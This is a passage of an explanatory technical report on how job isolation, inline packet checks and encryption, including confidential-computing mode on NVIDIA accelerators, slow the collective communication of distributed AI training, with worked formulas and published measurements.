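# What segmentation and encryption cost the collective communication of AI training

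## What do the chips in a training run send each other, and what are segmentation and encryption meant to stop?

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the memory needed to train a 405-billion-parameter model at about 12,900 gigabytes. An H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore divide the job among hundreds or thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialised for this kind of arithmetic. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs).

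The accelerators on one job depend on each other's results and exchange them many times a second. Much of this traffic consists of collective operations, communication steps in which every accelerator in a group takes part. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) name data theft, model theft and data poisoning as major threats to AI data centres. Operators can respond with segmentation, which limits the machines that any one machine can reach, and with encryption, which hides data in transit. Both act on the path that collective operations use and can slow them down.

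### One training step

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, divides a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model takes in text split into word fragments called tokens, and each layer turns one large array of numbers into the next. These intermediate arrays are called activations. After the last layer, the model predicts each next token, and a score called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were.

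The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. A full batch usually holds one to ten million tokens, far more than fits in memory, so the accelerators repeat the forward and backward passes on one mini-batch after another and add up the gradients. Finally, the weight update uses the summed gradients to adjust the parameters.

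The tutorial's calculations use a model the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. It has 128 million parameters in 12 layers, and each mini-batch holds 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens. At two bytes per number, the activations between two layers take up about 50 megabytes and a full set of gradients takes up 256 megabytes.

### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism gives each accelerator a full copy of the model and different text to process. The copies compute different gradients, and their weights would diverge if each updated using only its own. Before every update, the accelerators combine their gradients with an all-reduce, a collective operation that sums the values held by all members and gives each member the total.

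Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive stages, one per accelerator. A stage sends its activations to the next stage in the forward pass and receives gradients from it in the backward pass. Each transfer involves only two neighbouring stages, so it is not a collective, but a late transfer still leaves the receiving stage idle.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several accelerators. Each accelerator multiplies part of the same matrices, and they must add up their partial results before the layer can continue. In the standard scheme, this takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. With the timings that Avesani and colleagues assume for eight accelerators, an all-reduce occurs every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass.

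Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different accelerators hold different experts, so tokens move between accelerators by all-to-all, a collective in which every member sends a different piece of data to every other member. One all-to-all takes the tokens to their experts ("dispatch") and another brings the results back ("combine"). DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 58 MoE layers, so by NVIDIA's count a forward pass needs 116 all-to-alls. The backward pass doubles the total.

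| Method | What moves | Who takes part | How often | Size in the GPT-2 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | All copies of the model | Once per weight update | 256 MB |
| Pipeline | Activations, then their gradients | Two neighbouring stages | Once each way per mini-batch | 50 MB each way |
| Tensor | Partial results within a layer | The accelerators that share the layer | Four times per layer per mini-batch | 50 MB, 48 times in all |
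| Expert | The activations of single tokens | The accelerators that share the experts | Four times per MoE layer per mini-batch | About 44 MB sent each time |

The last row assumes eight accelerators, one expert per token and an even spread of tokens. Models that use several experts per token send proportionally more.

Large runs combine these methods. Engineers usually keep a tensor-parallel group inside one server, because its chips communicate so often, and let data-parallel and pipeline-parallel traffic cross between servers. Expert parallelism is harder to place because a model with hundreds of experts may need a group larger than one server, and its frequent exchanges then have to use the slower links between servers.

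### Ring all-reduce with three accelerators

For large arrays, an all-reduce usually passes data around a ring instead of having every member send its whole array to every other member. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the ring with three GPUs. Suppose accelerators A, B and C hold three numbers each and all need the column totals, which are 111, 222 and 333. In a real run, each "number" would be a third of the gradients. A sends only to B, B only to C, and C only to A. Bold type marks what has just changed.

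| | A holds | B holds | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 20, 30 | 100, 200, 300 |
| Step 1 | 1, 2, **303** | **11**, 20, 30 | 100, **220**, 300 |
| Step 2 | 1, **222**, 303 | 11, 20, **333** | **111**, 220, 300 |
| Step 3 | **111**, 222, 303 | 11, **222**, 333 | 111, 220, **333** |
| Step 4 | 111, 222, **333** | **111**, 222, 333 | 111, **222**, 333 |

In steps 1 and 2, called scatter-reduce, each accelerator adds the number it receives to its own, until each total is complete on one accelerator. Steps 3 and 4, called all-gather, only copy the finished totals around the ring.

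With *p* members and an array of size *M*, the ring takes 2(*p* − 1) steps, and each member sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* in total. Eight accelerators that combine 256 megabytes of gradients need 14 steps and send 448 megabytes each, compared with 1,792 megabytes each under the obvious method. However, the steps form a long chain in which each depends on the one before. B, for example, cannot pass on 11 in step 2 until A's 1 has arrived in step 1. For small arrays, the fixed delay of each step outweighs the transfer time, so communication software often arranges the members in a tree instead, which takes about 2 log₂ *p* steps, or six for eight accelerators.

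### All-to-all with four accelerators and four experts

Now take four accelerators that hold one expert and four tokens each, in a model whose router picks one expert per token. Expert 1 sits on accelerator 1, expert 2 on accelerator 2, and so on. The router might assign the sixteen tokens like this:

| Tokens from | To expert 1 | To expert 2 | To expert 3 | To expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
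| Accelerator 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Accelerator 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Accelerator 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Each accelerator keeps one token and sends three away, but accelerator 2 receives six tokens from the others and accelerator 1 receives only one. Expert 2 therefore has the most to compute, and the rest of the group waits for it. The combine step then reverses every flow, so accelerator 2 has six results to return. Each accelerator puts the results it receives back in their original order. If the router had picked several experts per token, each accelerator would also add those experts' outputs, weighted by the router's scores.

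*One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) treats dispatch and combine as all-to-all exchanges of variable size. *NCCL EP* (2026) explains that all members of an all-reduce exchange the same amount of data, whereas MoE routing changes with every forward pass and popular experts receive more traffic. Software can plan a ring once and repeat it thousands of times, but the sizes in an all-to-all aren't known until the router has run.

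### From one accelerator to another

Inside a server, accelerators communicate over a scale-up link, a very fast connection such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Switch chips let each accelerator reach all the others at high speed, and some newer systems extend the link to a whole rack.

Data for a more distant accelerator first crosses PCI Express (PCIe), the server's general-purpose internal connection, to a network card. The card sends it into the scale-out fabric, the network that joins servers and racks, which usually runs on InfiniBand or Ethernet. At the far end, another card passes it over PCIe to the receiving accelerator. NVIDIA says bandwidth between servers is five to ten times lower than NVLink's. A 200-megabyte dispatch takes about four milliseconds at 50 gigabytes per second, NVIDIA's figure for one generation of InfiniBand.

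In an October 2025 guide to AI networks, the switch maker Cisco describes a typical GPU server as having eight GPUs and connections to several separate networks. The back-end network carries the collectives. Other networks serve users, storage and administrators, although storage sometimes shares the users' network.

In ordinary networking, the operating system copies the data in every message, adds addresses, applies its firewall rules and passes the result to the network card. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this work becomes a bottleneck, so training clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system.

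*Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes RDMA in two stages. During set-up, software creates "queue pairs", which are the endpoints of a connection, and registers the areas of memory that the network card may access. After that, the application posts requests and the cards move the data themselves. With GPUDirect RDMA, the card moves data directly into or out of accelerator memory without passing it through the host's memory.

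RDMA traffic bypasses the operating system and, as Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoCE BALBOA*, every security feature in it. A host firewall cannot drop a packet that it never handles. RoCE v2, the form of RDMA that runs over routed Ethernet, also has no built-in encryption. Its safeguards are weak, and earlier research cited in the paper showed how easily an attacker can hijack an existing connection. Controls on RDMA traffic therefore have to act during set-up, or sit in the network card, the switch or the accelerator.

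### Segmentation, inline checks and encryption

Segmentation divides a network so that machines can reach only those that a policy permits. For training, an obvious place to divide it is the job boundary, which encloses all the accelerators assigned to one training job. Bedrock, a research system that *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) discusses, shows one way to do this for RDMA. It registers the parties to each connection, and a program on the switch forwards packets only from registered parties. Segmentation controls only which machines can reach each other. It doesn't limit what permitted machines send or prevent a device along the way from reading it.

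An inline check applies a policy to each packet as it passes through a network card, a data processing unit (a network card with processors of its own) or a switch. Bedrock's switch program is a simple example that enforces segmentation. More ambitious checks examine what a permitted party does with its access. Heer and colleagues built a network card that inspects packet contents with a machine-learning model. Such a check needs unencrypted contents, so it cannot work at a switch if the endpoints encrypt everything between them.

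Encryption keeps data secret, and some forms also protect its integrity. The standard cipher here is AES-GCM, which uses a secret key and a running counter to generate a stream of unpredictable bits that it combines with the data. It also computes a short tag from the encrypted result, which the receiver recomputes, rejecting the message if the two tags differ. An eavesdropper without the key can't read the data or change it unnoticed, but can still see how much data moves, when, and between which machines. The encryption example in *RoCE BALBOA* uses a simpler AES mode that produces no tag, so it doesn't protect integrity.

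Confidential computing (CC) mode combines isolation with encryption to protect a workload from the operator of the machine it runs on. The customer's software runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the operator's software never holds. Before any sensitive data moves, the hardware produces a signed report of what it has loaded and the customer verifies it, a step called attestation. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, CC mode then encrypts bulk copies over PCIe, the commands that the processor sends to the accelerator, and traffic between accelerators over NVLink, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a study from the company Confidential.ai. Data inside the accelerator's package stays unencrypted because the chip has to compute on it.

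Devices such as network cards and disks are outside this protection and are not allowed to read the virtual machine's private memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual workaround, in which software encrypts the data in private memory and copies it to a bounce buffer, a shared staging area in host memory, where the device reads it. Copies between the processor and an accelerator in CC mode also pass through bounce buffers. RDMA was designed largely to avoid such extra copies.

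"CC mode" means different things on different machines. Lee and colleagues trust only the chip packages and treat NVLink as open to tapping, so in their account all traffic between GPUs needs encryption. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes an arrangement for Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, in which one customer gets all the connected GPUs and the links between them count as private. On Blackwell B300 servers, several customers can share the NVLink switches in separate confidential partitions.

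### Who the measures are meant to stop

Segmentation exists mainly to keep out other tenants, who rent machines in the same facility but have no rights in the job. It protects less against attacks through shared hardware. *Noisy Neighbor* describes an attacker who takes bandwidth from a victim just by opening more queue pairs on the network card they share.

A compromised node inside the job is harder to deal with, because it already has the job's permissions and keys. A boundary around the job lets it reach the other members, and encryption protects its messages like any others. One false number it contributes to an all-reduce ends up in every member's total. An inline check might catch the node if its traffic looks different from normal traffic. The compromise need not start with a break-in. Guo and Tomlinson recall a malicious package that targeted users of PyTorch, a common training framework,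 in December 2022. Whether a job-wide boundary is enough depends largely on how seriously one takes this threat.

A compromised switch can read, alter, discard or misdirect the traffic that passes through it. If the same switch enforces the segmentation, the segmentation fails too. AES-GCM encryption between the endpoints still hides the contents and lets the receiver detect any alteration, but it can't stop the switch from discarding or misdirecting packets.

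Someone tapping a cable may only listen, and rules about who may connect don't prevent that, so the defence is encryption. Guo and Tomlinson warn of interception on the long links between data centres that train a single model together. Lee and colleagues include physical probes on PCIe and NVLink, which can be a few centimetres of wiring inside a server, among the attacks they consider.

The facility's operator is the strongest of the five adversaries. In Gu and colleagues' threat model for NVIDIA's CC mode, the attacker may control the host's operating system, its boot firmware and the software that runs the virtual machines, and may tamper with traffic between processor and accelerator. CC mode is designed to keep data secret and intact under these conditions. It does not guarantee that the job will keep running, because an operator can always switch the machine off. It also does not cover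 attackers who open the chip package to probe the circuits, and Lee and colleagues exclude side channels, which are leaks through clues such as timing. Operators also have to protect their facilities from malicious code that tenants bring in.

NVLink, RDMA and GPUDirect RDMA are fast largely because they remove steps between one accelerator's memory and another's. Checking or encrypting packets adds a step back. That step matters more in collectives because, as Cisco notes, a single slow transfer holds up the whole group, and the accelerators cannot start the next stage of the computation until the exchange is complete. But if an operator skips both protections for the sake of speed, a valuable model's gradients and activations are exposed to anyone who gains access to the path.

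## How does a security check or a cipher slow a collective operation?

Security measures add five kinds of cost to a collective operation.

| Cost | How it arises | Where it is largest |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time per message or operation | A cipher starts up, or a network card looks up a rule | Many small transfers |
| Lower bandwidth | A cipher or check handles data more slowly than the link carries it | Large transfers |
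| Extra header bytes | Every encrypted unit carries a counter and a tag | Small packets |
| Lost overlap | A transfer that used to run in the background now makes the program wait | Runs that hide most of their communication |
| Lost hardware features | A switch cannot add up numbers that it cannot read | All-reduces |

The slowdown comes from measures that act on data as it moves. A rule that acts only while software sets up a connection does not slow later messages.

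### One transfer

Engineers usually estimate the time for a transfer with a two-part formula, which *SpCCL* (2026) calls the Hockney model:

time = fixed latency + bytes / bandwidth

The fixed latency is the time to start the transfer plus the delay along the path, whatever the message's size. *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2020) adds encryption to the formula by giving the cipher its own latency and speed. If the sender encrypts the whole message before sending it, and the receiver waits for all of it before decrypting, the latencies add up and so do the times per byte. For large messages on 40-gigabit InfiniBand, this model predicted that encryption would add 221% to the transfer time, and the measured figure was 215%. The hardware is long out of date, but the close match supports the model.

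Splitting a message into pieces reduces the delay because the sender can encrypt one piece while the previous one is in transit. A large message then takes about as long as the slower of encryption and transmission. The cipher noticeably reduces bandwidth only if it is slower than the link, in which case the transfer runs at the cipher's speed. The same is true of an inline security check. One processor core in Asad and Grunseid's server encrypts at most 13.9 gigabytes per second, so fast links need ciphers built into the hardware.

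The table assumes a link that carries 150 gigabytes per second and a security measure that adds 12 microseconds to each operation, which is close to published figures for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. It compares this added delay with a 10% loss of bandwidth and leaves out the link's ordinary latency.

| Transfer | Unprotected | With the 12 µs toll | With 10% less bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 6,667 µs | 6,679 µs (+0.2%) | 7,407 µs (+11%) |
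| 50 MB | 333 µs | 345 µs (+4%) | 370 µs (+11%) |
| 1.8 MB | 12 µs | 24 µs (+100%) | 13.3 µs (+11%) |
| 64 KB | 0.43 µs | 12.43 µs (29 times as long) | 0.47 µs (+11%) |

The added delay is negligible for a gigabyte but makes up nearly all of the transfer time for 64 kilobytes. If ordinary latency already added 4 microseconds to the small transfer, the delay would make it take 3.7 times as long instead of 29 times.

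A 12-microsecond delay equals the time needed to transfer 1.8 megabytes at 150 gigabytes per second. A faster link would transfer more data in that time, so the same delay matters more as networks speed up. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, note that at 800 gigabits per second, flows of a few to tens of megabytes finish in roughly 100 microseconds. Another 12 microseconds would lengthen such a flow by about 12 percent, a noticeable delay.

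Small transfers are common in real training runs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that profiling the training of Apertus, a language model, revealed many small collectives in its communication-heavy phases. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes a training workload in which the average message is 20 kilobytes and 99% of messages are no larger than 50 kilobytes.

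Header bytes usually matter much less. In the 2020 encryption study, encryption adds 28 bytes to each message, or 0.04% of a 64-kilobyte message that software encrypts as one unit. If a network card encrypts every packet separately, the same 28 bytes add 0.7% to a 4,096-byte packet and 11% to a 256-byte one.

### Rings and all-to-alls

For a ring all-reduce among *p* members with an array of *M* bytes, the transfer formula becomes:

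ring time = 2(*p* − 1) × latency + 2(*p* − 1)/*p* × *M* / bandwidth

*Revisiting the Time Cost Model of AllReduce* (2024) has the same expression with a further term for the additions.

A great deal depends on whether the toll falls once per collective or once per step. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, describe a fixed cost each time a GPU starts an operation that involves other GPUs. Their employer, Tinfoil, runs AI models in CC mode for customers. An inline check that delays every message would instead add its toll at every step of the ring. Here is the difference for 256 megabytes of gradients at 150 gigabytes per second:

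| Members | Steps | Unprotected | 12 µs once | 12 µs at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 2,987 µs | +0.4% | +5.6% |
| 128 | 254 | 3,387 µs | +0.4% | +90% |

According to *SHORTCUT* (2025), the bandwidth term hardly changes as a ring grows, while the latency term rises in proportion to the number of members. A tree of 128 members needs only about 14 steps, so when a security check or cipher delays each step, engineers have a reason to use trees for larger arrays than they otherwise would.

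In an all-to-all, each member sends *p* − 1 messages of about *M*/*p* bytes. If members send them one after another and all are the same size, the formula in Cerar (2026), in *Enhancing the Performance Analysis of NCCL GPU Collectives*, a thesis from TU Wien, becomes:

all-to-all time = (*p* − 1) × (latency + *M* / (*p* × bandwidth))

A larger group therefore sends more messages, and each of them is smaller. Suppose every member starts with 50 megabytes of activations, as in the GPT-2 example. In a group of eight accelerators, each sends seven messages of 6.3 megabytes in 292 microseconds, and a fixed delay on every message adds 84 microseconds, or 29%. In a group of 64, each sends 63 messages of 0.8 megabytes, which take 328 microseconds, and the delays add 756. This is close to a worst case, because hardware that prepares several messages at once overlaps some of the delays, but the messages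 in MoE models can be much smaller.

### Lost hardware features

Some switches can do part of an all-reduce. Cerar describes NVLink SHARP, which adds up numbers in the switches inside a server, and SHARP, which does the same in InfiniBand switches between servers. Each accelerator sends its array to the switch about once and gets the total back. In a ring of eight, each accelerator sends 1.75 times the size of its array and also does additions, which takes processing power away from the model.

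A switch has to read numbers to add them. Verma and Drean explain that on Blackwell the NVLink switch lies outside the trusted hardware, so CC mode disables addition in the switch and all-reduces fall back to rings and trees. With eight accelerators, that means sending about 75% more data, on top of any time the encryption takes. An all-to-all loses little because it involves no addition.

*Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network Aggregation* (2019) discusses the conflict between encrypting traffic and having switches add the numbers in it. Its first suggestion is to leave training traffic unencrypted, because in-switch addition speeds up training so much. It also considers switches that decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, which would probably be expensive. Another option is a cipher that lets a switch add encrypted numbers without reading them, which the paper leaves for future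 work to test.

CC mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA on Asad and Grunseid's server, so data sent to another server has to go through bounce buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP, a newer standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines, to remove the need for these buffers once hardware and drivers support it.

### Lost overlap

Training software is designed to communicate and compute at the same time where possible. During the backward pass, for example, accelerators can combine the gradients they have finished while they compute the next ones. But the all-reduces of tensor parallelism typically cannot overlap with computation (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*).

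Encryption can make a program wait for a transfer that would otherwise run in the background. Verma and Drean found that in CC mode, a copy from the accelerator to the processor can block the program that requests it, even when the program asks for a background copy. When Asad and Grunseid served Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on a single B200 GPU, this blocking cut throughput by 34 to 39%, although each copy contained little more than the newest tokens. After they moved the copy to a separate thread and applied related fixes, a larger model on one B200 lost less than 1% of its throughput over a range of loads. These results are for inference, and training follows a different pattern, but they show that the size of a transfer can be a poor predictor of the delay it causes.

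Losing the overlap between communication and computation can slow training considerably. For MoE models such as DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA reports that expert all-to-alls take 30 to 40% of each step without overlap and under 5% with it. A security measure that prevented the overlap would therefore lengthen each step by roughly 36 to 58%, even if every link stayed as fast as before. That estimate is probably too high, because overlap also slows computation. NVIDIA's set-up reserves 20 of each GPU's processing units for communication, and matrix multiplication becomes roughly 20% less efficient.

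### From a slower collective to a slower training step

Let *f* be the exposed communication share, the fraction of a training step that accelerators spend waiting for communication that computation does not hide. Let *r* be the factor by which that waiting time grows. The rest of the step, 1 − *f*, stays the same, so:

new step time / old step time = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *r* = 1 + *f*(*r* − 1)

| Exposed share *f* | *r* = 1.1 | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 2 |
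|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| 0.7 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.70 |

The same cipher can thus slow one job by 5% and another by 35%, so a single figure for encryption overhead is of little use without the workload it was measured on.

Li and colleagues report production data from an unnamed company, covering five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20%, 27%, 53%, 43% and 55% of a step, respectively. Some of it may have run alongside computation, so these figures are best read as upper limits on *f*. A job with an exposed share of 0.7 would be badly communication-bound.

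The *r* in the formula is the growth in exposed communication time, the part that computation doesn't hide. Suppose an all-reduce takes 100 milliseconds and computation hides 80 of them, which leaves 20 exposed. If encryption lengthens the all-reduce by 10%, to 110 milliseconds, and computation still hides 80, the exposed part grows from 20 to 30 milliseconds, so *r* is 1.5. A benchmark of the collective alone would give 1.1, a 10% increase instead of 50%.

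Fully hidden communication has slack, so a modest slowdown may not delay training. An all-reduce of 80 milliseconds behind 100 milliseconds of computation can become 25% longer before anything has to wait for it. Even then, the longer communication slows the computation a little, because the two compete for the same hardware. *Leto* (2026), which models the length of training steps, includes a separate term for this interference and, for models without experts, assumes it is proportional to the amount of hidden communication. The simple formula omits both the slack and the interference, so it works best for communication that is exposed from the start, such as tensor-parallel all-reduces.

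### The slowest member sets the pace

In practice, some members of a group arrive late, and an all-reduce cannot finish without them. The calculations so far leave out this delay. In *Accelerating ALLREDUCE with a Persistent Straggler*, Devraj, Ding and colleagues (2025) found such delays in all nine of their small fine-tuning runs, on four or eight A100 GPUs. In up to half of the iterations, the last GPU arrived more than 8 milliseconds after the second-to-last, which is longer than the gigabyte transfer took in the earlier example.

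Rare delays in a security check slow a collective operation more than their average suggests, because the operation is late if *any* member is late. Suppose a check adds nothing to 999 of every 1,000 operations and one millisecond to the other. The average delay per operation for one member is only a microsecond, which would barely show up in a benchmark. If each of *p* members independently has a probability *q* of being delayed, the chance that at least one is delayed is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*p*.

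| Members | Chance that a collective is late | Average delay per collective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 µs |
| 8 | 0.8% | 8 µs |
| 128 | 12% | 120 µs |
| 1,000 | 63% | 632 µs |

A test on one server can therefore suggest that a check adds almost no delay, even if it would delay most of the collectives in a large job. For the same reason, Khashab and colleagues argue that high-percentile latency and the completion time of the slowest flow are better indicators of training efficiency than averages.

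Network communication times have long tails even without extra security. *FlashMoE* (2025) reports that on 32 A100s in a well-tuned supercomputer, the 95th-percentile communication time was 1.32 times the mean. In a 128-node all-reduce on a congested network, *Reimagining RDMA Through the Lens of ML* (2025) found a 99th percentile more than five times the median. Retransmissions and packets stuck behind other packets caused the delays. An inline check that wrongly dropped a packet would cause the same kind of retransmission.

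The table assumes that delays affect each member independently. If all members paused at the same moment, a group of 1,000 would lose only one microsecond on average, the same as a single accelerator. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case at ByteDance. The Python software on each worker occasionally stopped for hundreds of milliseconds to clear unused memory, and each pause held up the whole job. Engineers then made all workers pause together every 500 steps, which improved the performance of one job with 128 data-parallel groups by 12.6%. Operators could presumably do the same with security work they can schedule, such as changing keys or loading new rules.

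Lin and colleagues also found that 42.5% of the 3,079 jobs they analysed were at least 10% slower than they would have been without stragglers. Slow computation, not the network, caused most of the loss. ByteDance had built this network with spare capacity. On such a cluster, a small communication delay may not lengthen a job that is already waiting for a slow worker.

### Step time and throughput

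Some studies report how much longer a step takes, and others report how much throughput falls. The two percentages differ, and the gap widens as the slowdown grows. If step time rises by a fraction *x*:

loss of throughput = 1 − 1/(1 + *x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*)

In the other direction, a throughput loss of *L* means that each step takes *L*/(1 − *L*) longer.

| Rise in step time | Loss of throughput |
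|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 13% | 11.5% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

Lin and colleagues use the same conversion to express a slowdown as wasted GPU-hours, since a job keeps its GPUs for as long as it runs.

In one of Asad and Grunseid's training runs, CC mode raised the step time by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, and lowered the rate of computation by 12%, from 627 to 550 trillion operations per second. The two percentages are close because the slowdown is small. Verma and Drean, who tested different models on different machines, report throughput losses of 18 to 32%. Their steps therefore took about 22 to 48% longer, compared with 13% in Asad and Grunseid's run. An operator who loses 32% of throughput needs about 48% more accelerators to finish on the same date, even if the job scales perfectly.

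## What does it cost to isolate jobs and to check their packets in line?

A network can check a job's permissions once, while the job sets up its connections, or check every packet the job then sends. A one-off check delays the start of the job but does not slow its collectives. Checking every packet can slow them, by an amount that depends largely on whether hardware or software does the checking. Published tests of hardware isolation have found very small performance losses, but nearly all of them measured one machine sending data to another.

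### Partition keys, VNIs and overlays

InfiniBand separates jobs with partition keys. As NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* explains, an administrator defines groups of machines called partitions, and management software sends the definitions to every switch and network adapter. The hardware then blocks traffic between machines that don't share a partition. Full members of a partition may contact any other member, while limited members may contact only full members. Limited membership suits clients that need to reach a storage server but not each other. The accelerators in a training job would normally all be full members because they need to exchange data with each other.

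Partition keys don't encrypt traffic, so an eavesdropper can read it. Switches can read it too, so they can still add up the numbers in an all-reduce. InfiniBand has a separate key that restricts this addition to authorised switches.

In Slingshot, a supercomputer network from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), the sending card tags each packet with a whole number called a virtual network identifier (VNI). The switch forwards the packet only if the sending and receiving cards both have permission to use that VNI. The receiving card checks the VNI again before it delivers the data, according to Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*.

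Ethernet operators can build overlays, which are virtual networks that run on top of the physical one. In VXLAN, a common type, a switch at the edge of the network wraps each Ethernet frame in a packet that carries the tenant's identifier, and the switch at the far edge unwraps it. VXLAN allows about 16 million identifiers, compared with 4,096 in older virtual networks (VLANs), so every training job can have its own. In *ScaleAcross*, Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026) ran two small training jobs under separate identifiers in an emulated pair of data centres, and machines with different identifiers could not reach each other. They did not run the jobs without the overlay, so the experiments don't show how it affects performance.

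### What the network checks once and what it checks every time

Slingshot combines both kinds of check. When a program requests an RDMA endpoint, the card's driver checks whether the program may use the VNI it requests. After that, only the cards and switches compare VNIs, in hardware.

Some systems check a connection only when it opens. *JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MasQ, in which the operating system decides whether a queue pair may open but never inspects the packets that follow. An attacker with permission to open one connection can then forge packet headers to hijack another, because connection numbers and memory keys are predictable. NVIDIA points out that InfiniBand hardware discards any packet with the wrong memory key, but this doesn't stop an attacker who has guessed the right one.

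Janus, the system that Chen and colleagues built, checks every packet against a list of rules. The rules can also depend on the operation a packet carries, so an operator can let one machine read another's memory but not write to it. Ordinary firewall rules can't make this distinction because they match on addresses, ports and protocol, which are the same for reads and writes on one connection.

| System | What happens once | What happens on every packet |
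|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand partitions | Management software gives keys to adapters and switches | Hardware compares the partition key |
| Slingshot VNIs | The driver checks a program's right to use a VNI | The switch and the receiving card compare the VNI |
| VXLAN overlay | Switches learn which machines belong to which identifier | Edge switches wrap, label and unwrap the data |
| MasQ | The operating system allows or refuses a queue pair | Nothing |
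| Janus | The operator loads a list of rules | A data processing unit compares the headers with the rules |

### The cost of a separate VNI for each job

The most direct measurements of job isolation come from *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, a 2025 study by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and HPE, which makes Slingshot. They wanted to use Slingshot with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, which are isolated packages that share one operating system. Slingshot's driver identified programs by their Linux user number, which a program inside a container can change. The researchers altered the driver to identify programs by their container's network namespace, which programs inside the container cannot change, and wrote software that gives each job its own VNI.

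They tested the result on two nodes with Ampere Altra processors, using standard benchmarks that send messages from one node to the other. Each benchmark ran ten times, with 10,000 repetitions per run for throughput and 20,000 for latency. They compared three arrangements: no Kubernetes, Kubernetes with one VNI that every program could use, and Kubernetes with a separate VNI for the job. Throughput and latency differed by no more than 1%, which the researchers attributed to ordinary variation between runs.

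The setup without isolation used a shared VNI, so the test shows that a private VNI slows the network no more than a shared one. It doesn't show how fast the network would be if the cards and switches handled no labels, although few operators would have reason to run Slingshot that way.

Isolation slightly delayed the start of jobs. In a ramp test, the researchers submitted one job in the first second, built up to ten per second, held that rate and then tapered off. The median delay from submission to start rose by 3.5%. In a spike test, they submitted 500 jobs at once, and the median delay rose by 1.6%. Each job consisted of one container that printed a line of text, and Kubernetes caused most of the waiting. A training job is delayed this way only when it starts, so the added time is trivial over a run of days or weeks.

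The study tested no collective operations and nothing larger than two nodes. It also did not start any job with thousands of containers, which would be closer to what a large training run requires than 500 tiny jobs.

Watson and colleagues, some of whom also work at HPE, repeated the latency and throughput tests on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips. Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds in Kubernetes, whether or not the job had its own VNI, and 2.22 microseconds without Kubernetes. Watson and colleagues attribute the extra 0.89 microseconds to the boundary around the container's network, a delay that the earlier study didn't find. Large messages still reached the network's full 200 gigabits per second.

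An extra 0.89 microseconds per step could matter in a collective with many steps. A ring all-reduce among 128 members has 254 steps, so the delays would add up to 226 microseconds. According to the ring formula, at 200 gigabits per second that would lengthen a 256-megabyte all-reduce by only 1.1%, but a one-megabyte all-reduce by 35%. Communication software would probably use a tree for the smaller array, which would avoid most of the added delay. The delay comes from Kubernetes, so an operator who assigns VNIs through an ordinary supercomputer scheduler would avoid it.

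Every isolated container on Isambard-AI needs a hardware resource on the network card, and each card has only three of these available. Containers that used Slingshot also had to run with elevated privileges, which Watson and colleagues admit undermines the isolation they were trying to provide.

### When software handles each message

RDMA transfers data without involving the operating system, so a software check has to put the operating system, or some other program, back on the path. In *CoRD*, Planeta, Bierbaum and colleagues (2023) measured the overhead this adds. They changed the drivers so that every request to send or receive goes through the operating system, which could then apply a rule to it. The network card still copies the data directly to and from the application's memory.

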